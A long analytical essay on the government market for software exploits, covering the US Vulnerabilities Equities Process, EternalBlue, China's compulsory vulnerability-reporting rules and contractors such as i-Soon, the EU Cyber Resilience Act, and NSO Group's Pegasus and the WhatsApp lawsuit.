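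In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. James Comey, the FBI's director at the time, said the tool cost more than he would earn in his remaining seven years and four months in the job, which implied a price of at least $1.3 million. Senator Dianne Feinstein later gave the price as $900,000. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the FBI to keep the price and the seller's name secret.

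The Washington Post identified the seller in 2021 as Azimuth Security, a small Australian firm that had since become part of L3Harris. Azimuth's researchers started with a flaw in code that Apple used to connect accessories to the phone, written by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They added two more exploits to gain full control, then ran a program that tried every passcode. Mozilla fixed the flaw a month or two later, without knowing about the FBI's use of it, and the chain of exploits stopped working. The FBI had paid around a million dollars for the chain, which worked only on certain iPhones and for a few months at most.

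### The CIA's purchases

In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files from the CIA's hacking division under the name Vault 7. Smeets reported for the Council on Foreign Relations that the CIA had bought four of fourteen iPhone exploits. That figure covers one product at one time, and the agency may have relied on outsiders more or less for other targets. WikiLeaks said the CIA had obtained other exploits from the NSA, the FBI and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so agencies do share exploits, at least when they have no seller to consult.

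Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, had stolen the files, and a court later sentenced him to 40 years in prison. The CIA's review found that staff in the hacking division had shared administrator passwords. It also concluded that the agency might never have noticed the theft if Schulte had secretly passed the files to a foreign government. Exploit buyers worry that sellers will break promises of exclusivity, but in this case the buyer's own employee was the source of the leak.

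### Who decides whether to keep a flaw secret

An agency that learns of a zero-day is supposed to submit it to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to tell the software maker or keep the flaw for use. The government set up the process in 2010 and kept it secret until 2014, when it acknowledged the process while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The journalist Kim Zetter recounts this history in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, published in her newsletter, Zero Day. Michael Daniel, who was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that in the first few years only the NSA reviewed its zero-days, and did so internally.

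The U.S. government (2015) released the original policy after a lawsuit, with many passages blacked out. That policy already covered flaws that contractors found while working for an agency. A revised charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (U.S. government, 2017), puts ten bodies on the review board: the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Commerce and the Treasury, the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office. The NSA and Cyber Command take part through the Defense Department, and the FBI through the Justice Department. The National Security Council oversees the process, but the NSA, one of the main users of exploits, runs the secretariat.

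An agency that knows of a flaw submits a description and a recommendation on whether to disclose it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, who have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to tell the software maker. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews the case every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are using the flaw. The board can also choose something in between, such as warning only selected organisations or restricting how agencies use the flaw.

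The charter lists questions for members to consider but does not assign them weights. The defensive questions are how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do, and whether users would install a fix. Members also consider how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, policing or military operations, whether another method would do the same job, and how companies and allied governments would react if they learned that the United States had known about the flaw. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that even Microsoft struggles to answer some of the defensive questions, because other manufacturers build its code into medical devices and banking machines without the company's knowledge.

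### The exception for purchased exploits

Accounts differ on whether agencies have to submit the exploits they buy to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. DeSombre Bernsen writes that all vulnerabilities sold to the government go through the process unless an agency obtains a waiver for urgent national security needs. According to Zero Day, flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt. The agency has to report them only to the chair of the review board, and the other members are told how many flaws each agency has left out but nothing else about them.

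The second account fits the facts better. The 2017 charter makes an exception for agreements with partners, and the San Bernardino exploit never went through a review. The FBI said in April 2016 that it had bought the use of a method without the technical details, so it could not have described the flaw to the board. A government buyer can thus avoid a review by agreeing to keep the exploit secret or by not asking how it works.

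Zetter points out that a seller needs a non-disclosure agreement when it wants to sell the same exploit to other customers. The non-disclosure exception therefore covers the flaws that other governments are most likely to have, where the defensive case for disclosure is strongest. Without the exception, though, sellers of non-exclusive exploits might refuse to deal with American agencies, since any sale could lead to the software maker fixing the flaw.

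### What the published figures show

Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it reviewed, without saying how many that was. The first annual count appeared in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, a single page that Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2025. The government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had decided in earlier years to keep the other 10 secret.

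If those 29 were 90% of the year's new cases, the board kept only about three. Nobody outside the government can check this, because the page doesn't say how many flaws were reviewed or kept. It also doesn't say how long agencies had held the ten older flaws or why the board changed its mind. If it did so because other hackers had started using them, that would be rare evidence of how often others find the same flaws as the government. Whatever the true percentage is, it excludes the exempt purchases.

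Congress receives more information than the public because federal law requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified annual count of flaws submitted and disclosed. The public version should also state how many of the disclosed flaws now have fixes, but the intelligence agencies do not collect this figure. An aide to Wyden told Zero Day that the public still cannot see how often agencies that want to use a flaw outvote those that want it fixed.

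### The arguments for keeping flaws and for disclosing them

Agencies keep flaws mainly because they cannot reach some targets without them. Exploits also give police an alternative to weakening everyone's security. The FBI, for example, got into Farook's phone without forcing Apple to build a tool that might have worked on millions of others. Disclosure may also protect few people if nobody else was going to find the flaw, so the low rediscovery rate in the RAND study matters a great deal to this debate.

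But the agencies and the people they protect use the same products as their targets. Google's Android and Apple's iPhone software together run on 99% of the world's mobile phones, so a flaw that lets the NSA read a foreign official's messages probably exists in an American official's phone too. Someone may also steal a secret exploit, a risk that rediscovery rates do not measure.

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency appears to have developed it in-house. According to the Washington Post, the NSA used it for more than five years, and some officials worried about what would happen if it got out. When the NSA realised it had lost control of the exploit, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

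On 12 May the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. The worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, NotPetya, a destructive program that the same governments attributed to Russia's military, also used EternalBlue and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage.

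Microsoft's fix had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so EternalBlue was by then an n-day, and supporters of secrecy can point out that the victims had not installed the fix. An earlier warning would still have given those organisations years to update or replace their computers, and many would have done so. The NSA also benefited from keeping the flaw secret, while the hospitals and companies harmed after the agency lost control of the exploit had no say in the decision. The case for keeping a flaw secret is therefore weakest for widely used software in which one infected computer can attack the next. An exploit like the FBI's, which worked only with the phone in hand, could not have caused such an outbreak.

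### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration wants to do more hacking and to involve private companies more. It requested nearly $20.5 billion for military cyberspace activities in the 2027 fiscal year, up about 36% from $15.1 billion the year before, according to MeriTalk. The total includes money for defending the military's own networks and does not separate out spending on exploits. Cyber Command's part of the request includes a project to bring AI into its offensive and defensive operations, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

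An agency that buys an exploit can keep the code, but one that pays for a commercial AI model can suddenly lose access to it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model after the White House imposed limits in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

The administration has also had to deal with flaws found by AI. Executive Order 14409, signed that same month, set up tests of AI models' hacking abilities but did not explain how the flaws the models discover should reach defenders, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a programme to find, rank and fix such flaws faster (Muncaster, 2026, *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*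 (Geller, 2026) thought the government was promising too much, though they expected the programme to help organisations decide what to fix first.

A larger supply of flaws also strains the equities process, which gives several agencies five days to consider each one. Jason Healey and Daniel, the former Obama adviser, argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that AI will discover so many vulnerabilities that the government must change how it decides which to keep. The administration could make such changes without new legislation, because the law covers only reporting to Congress. Healey warned after the 2024 election that the administration might instead make secrecy the default.

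Private companies may soon carry out operations as well as supply the tools. In October 2025 thirty experts from government, industry, universities and investment firms met at Dartmouth College to discuss the American market for offensive hacking. In the resulting report, *From Chaos to Capability*, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus concluded that the government had no coherent public framework for working with private firms in this area. On 12 August 2026 a presidential memorandum created a programme under which approved companies can spy on and disrupt certain transnational criminal groups. According to *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026), the departments of Justice and Homeland Security will direct the programme.

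Companies that join the programme will probably need exploits, so they could become a new group of American buyers. Whether they join depends partly on legal risk. The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has an exception for authorised law enforcement and intelligence work, but DeSombre Bernsen notes that no court has tested whether it protects contractors. Harding (2026), in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, likewise thinks much will depend on how much risk companies will take. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that in mid-October the administration was preparing to appoint the programme's leaders but had not decided how to pay participating companies or what protection to give them.

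## China's compulsory reporting and state contractors

Companies that join the American programme would break into targets as well as supply the tools, as Chinese contractors have done for years. The Chinese government also has a source of vulnerabilities that no American agency has. Since September 2021, it has required companies to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, often before a fix exists.

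### Who has to report

Three Chinese authorities issued the Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator). Duan and Xie (2021), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, set out the duties they impose in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*.

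Companies that provide hardware or software have the heaviest duties. Once they learn of a flaw in a product, they must assess it, fix it promptly and tell customers how to protect themselves. Within two days they must also report it to a platform run by the industry ministry. The report must cover the flaw's technical characteristics and likely impact, according to *China* (2024), a study by the French security company Intrinsec. DeSombre Bernsen adds that the authorities encourage companies to include code demonstrating the flaw, which would save an attacker some work. Foreign companies that do business in China must also report flaws.

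Companies that only run a network must fix flaws in their own systems, but Duan and Xie list no duty to report those flaws. Independent researchers don't have to report flaws either, though the rules encourage them to tell the product's maker and several government databases. One of these databases belongs to a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

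Other accounts describe a wider duty to report. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a vulnerability must tell the government. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, say that companies must also report flaws in products they use. The difference matters mainly when a researcher keeps a flaw secret, which breaks no rule on Duan and Xie's reading. A researcher who wants the flaw fixed will tell the maker, which must then report it anyway.

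Regulators seem to prefer the wider reading. In late 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in software worldwide. The engineer told the American foundation that maintains Log4j, which the rules allow, but Alibaba did not tell the industry ministry. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. The penalty was mild, but it gave other companies a reason to report flaws in software they had not written.

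### What a Chinese researcher may sell

Two provisions close off the foreign market. The first prohibits unlawfully collecting, selling or publishing information about vulnerabilities. The second prohibits people who search for vulnerabilities from giving unpublished ones to anyone overseas except the product's maker.

A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in the iPhone may therefore report it to Apple and accept a bounty, but may not sell it to Crowdfense or an American defence contractor. Because the ban covers foreign companies that did not make the product, it applies even to those that buy flaws to get them fixed, such as the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the Pwn2Own hacking contest.

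Schneier's comment that the rules "just" block the cyber-arms trade is true of sales abroad but not of sales within China, where the rules forbid only unlawful sales and Chinese companies still sell hacking tools to the government.

According to Duan and Xie in 2021, a researcher who breaks the ban on unlawful sales can lose the proceeds, be detained for up to 15 days and be fined up to 1 million yuan (about $145,000), even if the sale is not a crime. The fine is small compared with the price of a good iPhone exploit, but the researcher would also be barred from important network security jobs for five years. The penalties may now be heavier, because China has since amended the Cybersecurity Law on which they are based, with effect from January 2026.

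The reporting rules appear unchanged. In June 2026 a regulatory tracker, Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*, listed them as in force and showed no amendments. A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, still gives the two-day limit, though it applies it to network operators as well.

Stricter controls may follow. The Ministry of Public Security's *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), a draft law on preventing cybercrime, would require anyone who makes or sells tools for breaking into computer systems to register with the authorities and record the real identities of buyers and users, which would give the police a customer list for the domestic trade. The draft would also forbid people to test someone else's network without permission from its operator or the authorities, and testers with permission would still have to notify the police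 five working days ahead. It would also apply to Chinese citizens abroad whose violations harm China's interests.

*New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026) argues that the draft cybercrime law would give the state first access to newly discovered flaws. But Nie relies on the advance notice that police would receive of a test, which would not include the tester's findings. Another article of the draft comes closer to supporting the argument, because it would require security companies to report "major threat intelligence" and program samples, which could include exploits caught in use. Public comment on the draft closed in March 2026, and Nie expects the legislature to pass it by late 2027.

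### Do the reports reach the intelligence service?

Cary and Del Rosso traced an indirect route from companies to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Companies report to the industry ministry, which must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC distributes the contents of its own database to partner organisations. Its published list of partners includes the Beijing office of the MSS's 13th Bureau and Beijing Topsec, a contractor for the Chinese military. Intrinsec, however, writes that companies send their reports directly to the MSS's database.

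The list is good evidence that an office of the intelligence service can obtain reports. It does not show which reports the office receives, or whether they arrive before the software maker releases a fix.

The evidence of offensive use is stronger for the database that the 13th Bureau runs itself, which is older than the 2021 rules. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future analysed when this database published vulnerabilities and concluded that the MSS had probably delayed publishing serious ones while its hackers used them. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the MSS then wiped the historical data from the database's website.

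The number of companies partnered with the bureau's database grew from 15 in 2016 to 151 in 2023. To join the top tier, a company must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso used the requirements for all the tiers to calculate that the partners employ at least 1,190 vulnerability researchers and supply at least 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, including 141 critical ones. These totals assume that every partner meets its quotas, which outsiders cannot check because the database does not credit its entries to companies. The totals also don't show how many of the vulnerabilities an attacker could use.

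Events after the 2021 rules took effect are harder to interpret. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days and called the rules a likely cause, but it had less than a year of data. CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign company told Cary and Del Rosso that it was reporting flaws in its products to the ministry but hearing about far fewer from researchers in China than before. The ministry may have been withholding flaws for use in attacks, or it may just have been bad at passing reports on.

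Some accounts overstate this evidence. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'*, for example, says Cary and Del Rosso's study makes clear that state hackers receive the reports. The study shows that organisations with offensive missions have access to the reports, and infers that they use them. It does not trace any individual flaw from a company's compulsory report to an attack.

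The reports could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read them, they can learn to recognise an attack before a fix is available, which would give them an advantage over their Western competitors. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. China also seems to be slow to install fixes. A week after a serious flaw in the web programming language PHP was disclosed in 2026, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its vulnerable services and China only 4%, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026).

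### From foreign contests to the Tianfu Cup

The government began cutting Chinese researchers off from foreigners several years before the reporting rules. In July 2016 the authorities arrested the founders of WooYun, a website where Chinese hackers reported flaws and exchanged ideas with foreign colleagues, and the site went offline. Some specialists suspect the MSS wanted to control the vulnerability market, but DeSombre Bernsen presents this as speculation.

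Chinese teams used to be among the strongest at Pwn2Own, a contest where hackers win money for breaking into popular products and the organisers report the flaws to the software makers. In 2017 the head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, argued that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" that should stay in China. Cary and Del Rosso write that the police ministry banned researchers from travelling to foreign contests that year. DeSombre Bernsen dates the ban to a 2018 regulation, which also required contestants at home to report their discoveries to the ministry. The dates may differ because an informal instruction came before the written rule. Chinese participation in Pwn2Own fell to zero, and one company, Beijing Chaitin, said it would give priority to submitting flaws to the MSS database.

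The Tianfu Cup, a Chinese version of Pwn2Own, opened in Chengdu in November 2018. A Qihoo 360 researcher, Qixun Zhao, won $200,000 for an exploit chain that took control of an iPhone when its owner visited a web page. Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the chain before the fix to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority that the Chinese government keeps under heavy surveillance. The magazine also reported that American officials had discovered the attacks and told Apple.

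Zhao suggested that the attackers had probably used the exploit only after the fix, but Google's and Apple's findings put the attacks earlier. How the exploit got from the contest to the attackers is less certain, because that account depends on unpublished American intelligence. The evidence in this case is still much more specific than the evidence about the compulsory reports, since it concerns a known exploit, a date and a group of victims. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the police ministry still receives the contest's entries and passes unfinished ones to private companies to turn into working exploits.

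The restrictions have not stopped Chinese researchers from helping foreign software makers. Between 2017 and 2023 they accounted for 27% of the vulnerabilities reported to the bounty programmes of Apple, Google's Android and Microsoft. Some American specialists think the security services tolerate this because talented hackers want international recognition and might otherwise leave the field. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* points out that the state relies on a fairly small group of elite civilian hackers to find the most important flaws, which gives it a reason to keep them content.

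### i-Soon and the price of a mailbox

Many Chinese agencies don't want an exploit at all. They want to read someone's messages, and they will pay a contractor to get them.

The best evidence comes from i-Soon, a hacking company in Chengdu with about a hundred staff. In February 2024 someone published its internal chats and marketing material online. The company hacked targets on request, sold data it had already stolen and supplied software for customers to use themselves. Its website had listed more than 56 clients, from the national police ministry to city police bureaus, some of which DeSombre Bernsen compares in size to the Pittsburgh police department. i-Soon also worked as a subcontractor for Qi An Xin, a much larger security company, and obtained vulnerabilities from other companies when it had none of its own.

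In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers with hacking offences. The US Justice Department said i-Soon billed the police and intelligence ministries between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. Agencies ordered some of the break-ins. In other cases i-Soon chose the victim itself and then sold, or tried to sell, the data to at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus across China. No court has tested these allegations, because the defendants are out of American reach, but they match the leaked files on the kind of work i-Soon did and who paid for it.

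A Chinese bureau could buy between 10 and 100 mailboxes for the $750,000 to $1 million that an American agency might pay for one exploit. The contractor, i-Soon, also took more of the risk, because it charged for mailboxes it had actually opened. It could use whatever method was cheapest, such as an email that tricked the victim into giving up a password.

Prices are also low because a contractor in China has few other lawful customers. According to DeSombre Bernsen, the government takes advantage of this to underpay its hackers. The government also keeps its most sensitive work in-house, so i-Soon's prices, like Hacking Team's, are poor evidence of prices at the top of the market. Stolen data, like exploits, is also sold through brokers. On the day of the i-Soon charges, prosecutors charged two other Chinese hackers in a separate case, and the US Treasury sanctioned one of them, Zhou Shuai,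 as a data broker.

China also looks for exploits abroad. DeSombre Bernsen thinks COSEINC, the Singapore firm that once offered Hacking Team outdated exploits, probably sold to the Chinese government.

### How an exploit passes to weaker teams

Chinese agencies can also save money by using an exploit for longer. A Western agency that wants to stay hidden has good reason to abandon an exploit once defenders notice it. The specialists DeSombre Bernsen interviewed believe that China instead passes its own exploits to less skilled hackers at that point.

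At first, only the most skilled groups, which the interviewees called "A-teams", have access to a new zero-day, and they use it against important targets. Once someone outside discovers the flaw, secrecy is worth less and the government lets other groups use the exploit. These groups attack as many systems as they can before the software maker releases a fix, then attack systems whose owners have not installed it. By the time the "D-teams" get the exploit, they may be using it against targets they could have reached with a much cheaper method.

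The main example is an attack on Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs companies' email. In early January 2021 a Chinese group began exploiting an unknown flaw in it. Two days later a Taiwanese researcher known as Orange Tsai reported the same flaw to Microsoft. Several other Chinese groups were using the exploit before Microsoft released a fix on 2 March, and within a day the attacks had become widespread.

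The attacks before 2 March are better evidence of sharing than the later ones, because once the fix was out, any competent hacker could compare the old and new code to find the flaw. But even the earlier attacks do not prove that the government distributed the exploit, since the groups could have bought it from the same contractor or copied it from one another. DeSombre Bernsen also raises the possibility that someone obtained the flaw from Orange Tsai. Her interviewees had seen the same pattern with flaws in web servers and office network equipment, which makes coincidence less likely.

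Chinese agencies can accept the greater risk of detection because getting caught has few consequences for them. Officials in Beijing learned this soon after the American security company Mandiant publicly identified a Chinese military hacking unit in 2013. Most hackers indicted since then were not planning to visit a country that would extradite them, and most of the companies under sanctions did little business in the West.

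A government can also acquire an exploit without buying it, by detecting an attack that uses it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had exploited a flaw linked to NSA hacking tools before those tools leaked in 2017. The group may have found the flaw independently, or it may have noticed the NSA using the exploit and copied it.

### The European duty to report attacks

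The European Union now has compulsory reporting as well. Since 11 September 2026 its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the attacks and more detail within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

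| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker must report | Any vulnerability in its product | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | A national cyber response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| Further recipients | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC | Response teams in other EU countries where the product is available |

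Critics said that the European law would also give governments early knowledge of flaws they could exploit. In October 2023, during negotiations over the text, more than fifty security specialists warned in an open letter that dozens of government bodies would gain access to a running list of unpatched vulnerabilities. They said that agencies might use the list for surveillance and that hackers would have a strong reason to steal it. They wanted the law to forbid intelligence agencies from using the reports. The final version allows the response team that first receives a report to delay sharing it on security grounds. A delay means that fewer governments see the report early, but the government that first received it can still use it.

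The objection is weaker against the European law than against the Chinese rules. A European agency would learn about a flaw that someone else was already using and that the manufacturer was probably trying to fix, so it might have only days or weeks to exploit it. The Chinese ministry also receives reports of flaws that no attacker has used, which are worth far more to a spy. The EU does not require a report when a researcher privately tells a manufacturer about a flaw that shows no sign of having been used in an attack.

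Governments that buy exploits may lose more from the European law than they gain. When a manufacturer discovers that an exploit is being used, response teams across the EU may hear about it within days. The manufacturer often can't tell which government is behind the attack, so an operation by an EU member's own intelligence service could trigger the same warning as a Chinese one.

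## NSO Group and spyware sold as a service

A police force in a small country may want to read a few dozen suspects' phones a year. It could not justify paying millions for an exploit chain that might stop working within months, and it has no staff who could operate one. Spyware companies serve such customers by buying or building a chain once, renting out its use to many governments and replacing it when it breaks. The Israeli company NSO Group is the best documented of these companies, because WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, sued it in 2019 and obtained testimony from its executives.

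### What the customer pays for

NSO's product, Pegasus, copies a phone's messages and can track its location and turn on its microphone and camera. According to WhatsApp's court filings, an officer only has to enter a phone number, and NSO's system delivers the exploit, installs the implant and returns the data. The customer agency needs investigators who can interpret the data, but it doesn't need hackers, and NSO trains its staff.

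A licence limits how many phones the customer can monitor at once. In 2016, The New York Times published an NSO price list with charges of $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for ten iPhones, plus 17% of the total each year for maintenance. That comes to $115,000 per phone before maintenance. From 2018 to 2020, according to testimony in the WhatsApp case, the standard price for European governments was $7 million for 15 phones at a time, or about $467,000 each. This is about four times the earlier price per phone, but the two prices may cover different services.

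Spreading the cost of exploits across many customers makes them affordable. In 2021 NSO reported 60 customers in 40 countries. If it bought an iPhone exploit chain for $7 million, the highest price Crowdfense was offering in 2024, the cost would be about $117,000 per customer. The chain is only part of the expense. According to trial testimony, NSO spent $59 million on research and development in 2024, which would be nearly $1 million per customer if it still had 60.

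Sharing also shortens an exploit's useful life, because every infected phone is another chance for someone to notice it. If each infection had a one in a thousand chance of exposing the exploit chain, an agency that attacked ten phones would have a 99% chance of keeping the chain secret. A company whose customers attacked 1,400 phones, about as many as in the WhatsApp case, would have a chance of about 25%. A spyware company therefore needs a steady supply of replacements, which makes it a regular customer for researchers and brokers.

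NSO used three ways of infecting phones through WhatsApp. Each time WhatsApp blocked one, deliberately or through a routine update, NSO developed another, and it continued after WhatsApp sued. Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this history in her *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction* (2025). NSO's head of research answered "this is our business" when WhatsApp's lawyers asked whether the company still worked on getting round WhatsApp's security.

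Some customers may not need a full chain. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's annual review of zero-days (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), describes malicious image files used to attack Samsung phones through a single flaw. The victim probably had to tap the image first. Once the phone had saved it, a Samsung service scanned it automatically, and the attacker gained access to every photo and video in the phone's media library. Google did not identify the attacker, but a spyware company could sell an exploit like this without the cost of taking over the whole phone.

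### How many zero-days spyware companies use

Google tracks zero-days, which it defines as vulnerabilities that attackers exploited before a fix was available. It counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more of them to spyware companies and their customers than to governments' own hacking groups.

Spyware companies' lead over state groups is narrow. Google attributed only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. It linked 18 definitely or probably to spyware companies and 15 to state groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Criminals accounted for the other nine. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* (2026) gives lower figures of 15 and 12 because it leaves out the probable cases. Spyware companies therefore accounted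 for 43% of the attributed zero-days but only 20% of the total, and the 48 unattributed cases could easily put state groups ahead.

The method of counting also inflates the spyware companies' share. Google counts individual flaws, and breaking into a phone often takes a chain of three or more, so 18 flaws might amount to only six chains. Charrier and colleagues note that investigators recovered more complete chains in 2025 than before, which raised the count. State groups prefer to attack routers and security equipment, where one flaw may be enough and few owners run software that would detect an attack.

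Above all, Google can count only attacks that someone has detected and disclosed, so a good exploit that an agency uses sparingly may never be counted. Although the figures are strong evidence that spyware companies use many zero-days, they do not reliably measure those companies' share of the market. They also draw a sharper line between companies and governments than exists in the trade, since most of these companies sell mainly to governments.

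### What Israeli licences did and did not prevent

Israel treats Pegasus as a defence export. Under a 2007 law, NSO needs a licence from the Defence Ministry to market the product to a foreign customer and another to deliver it. The ministry can therefore veto any sale. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Israel had blocked Pegasus sales to Ukraine and Estonia for fear of angering Russia.

NSO cancelled its contract with Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, but the same newspaper reported that Israel encouraged the company to go on working there. In these cases the licences served Israeli diplomacy, and Israel seems to have given less weight to the risk of abuse.

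A licence also determines which government gets Pegasus, but the abuse usually comes later, when that government chooses its targets. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which eleven campaign groups submitted in support of WhatsApp, lists 30 pro-democracy protesters in Thailand, 35 journalists, activists and lawyers in Jordan, and 60 Catalan politicians, lawyers and activists. The groups oppose NSO, but much of their evidence comes from forensic examinations of victims' phones.

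After the United States put NSO on its Entity List in November 2021, Israel reportedly cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli spyware from 102 to 37. It also made buyers sign a declaration that they would use the spyware only against terrorism and serious crime. Two Serbian journalists were nonetheless targeted with Pegasus in February 2025.

NSO could do more to enforce its customers' promises than a broker who has handed over an exploit, because customers depend on it for updates. It says it has cut off customers for misuse. But its accounts of how much it can see of customers' activity have varied. Access Now quotes NSO as saying once that it lacked enough data to identify misuse, and another time that it could not act without checking a customer's activity. An employee told the New Yorker that the company received an immediate report of every phone hacked.

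Israeli control has also made it harder for foreign courts to investigate. A Spanish inquiry into the use of Pegasus against members of the government stalled because Israel did not cooperate.

### WhatsApp v. NSO

In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that NSO was using a flaw in the app's voice-calling feature to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued in California that October under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar state law, and for breach of its terms of service. It argued that NSO had misused WhatsApp's servers, regardless of what NSO's customers then did with the phones.

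NSO replied that it was acting for foreign governments and shared their immunity from lawsuits. A federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, rejected this argument in 2021. According to Midpage's case summary, *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group*, the court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act alone determines which organisations can claim immunity. A private company that no state owns does not qualify, even if all its customers are governments. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal.

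Hamilton ruled in December 2024 that NSO was liable. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's code and built a modified version of the app, which sent messages that the real app could not. These messages passed through WhatsApp's California servers 43 times in May 2019, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for the cost of responding to the attacks and 376 times as much, $167,254,000, in punitive damages. That October, Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, nine times the first award, which she considered the highest ratio the Constitution allowed in this case. A higher ratio would have required "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought there had been too few cases about smartphone surveillance to say that NSO's conduct met that standard. The reduced total of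 $4,447,190 was less than NSO's standard price for monitoring 15 phones.

The injunction was a greater threat to NSO. Hamilton permanently barred the company from developing or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp, reverse-engineering the app or opening accounts on it, and ordered it to destroy the code it had built for the purpose. NSO said such an order would put it out of business. Hamilton answered that WhatsApp sells privacy, so NSO damages WhatsApp's business by reading users' messages, even if the attack no longer passes through WhatsApp's servers.

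The judge excluded NSO's government customers, which were not parties to the case, from its scope. The injunction therefore doesn't stop a foreign agency from hacking WhatsApp users, but it forbids NSO from supplying the means to do so.

Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links. Its only evidence was a statement by a Meta investigator, who said the accounts matched earlier NSO activity but did not reveal how he had made the match. Hamilton refused on 16 October because WhatsApp had not proved a violation, though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail.

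In *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026), Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that demanding such disclosures would give the industry complete impunity. Courts can limit sensitive evidence to the other side's outside lawyers and experts, so requiring disclosure may have a less extreme effect. But Apple, like WhatsApp, thought the risk too great, and dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing its security methods.

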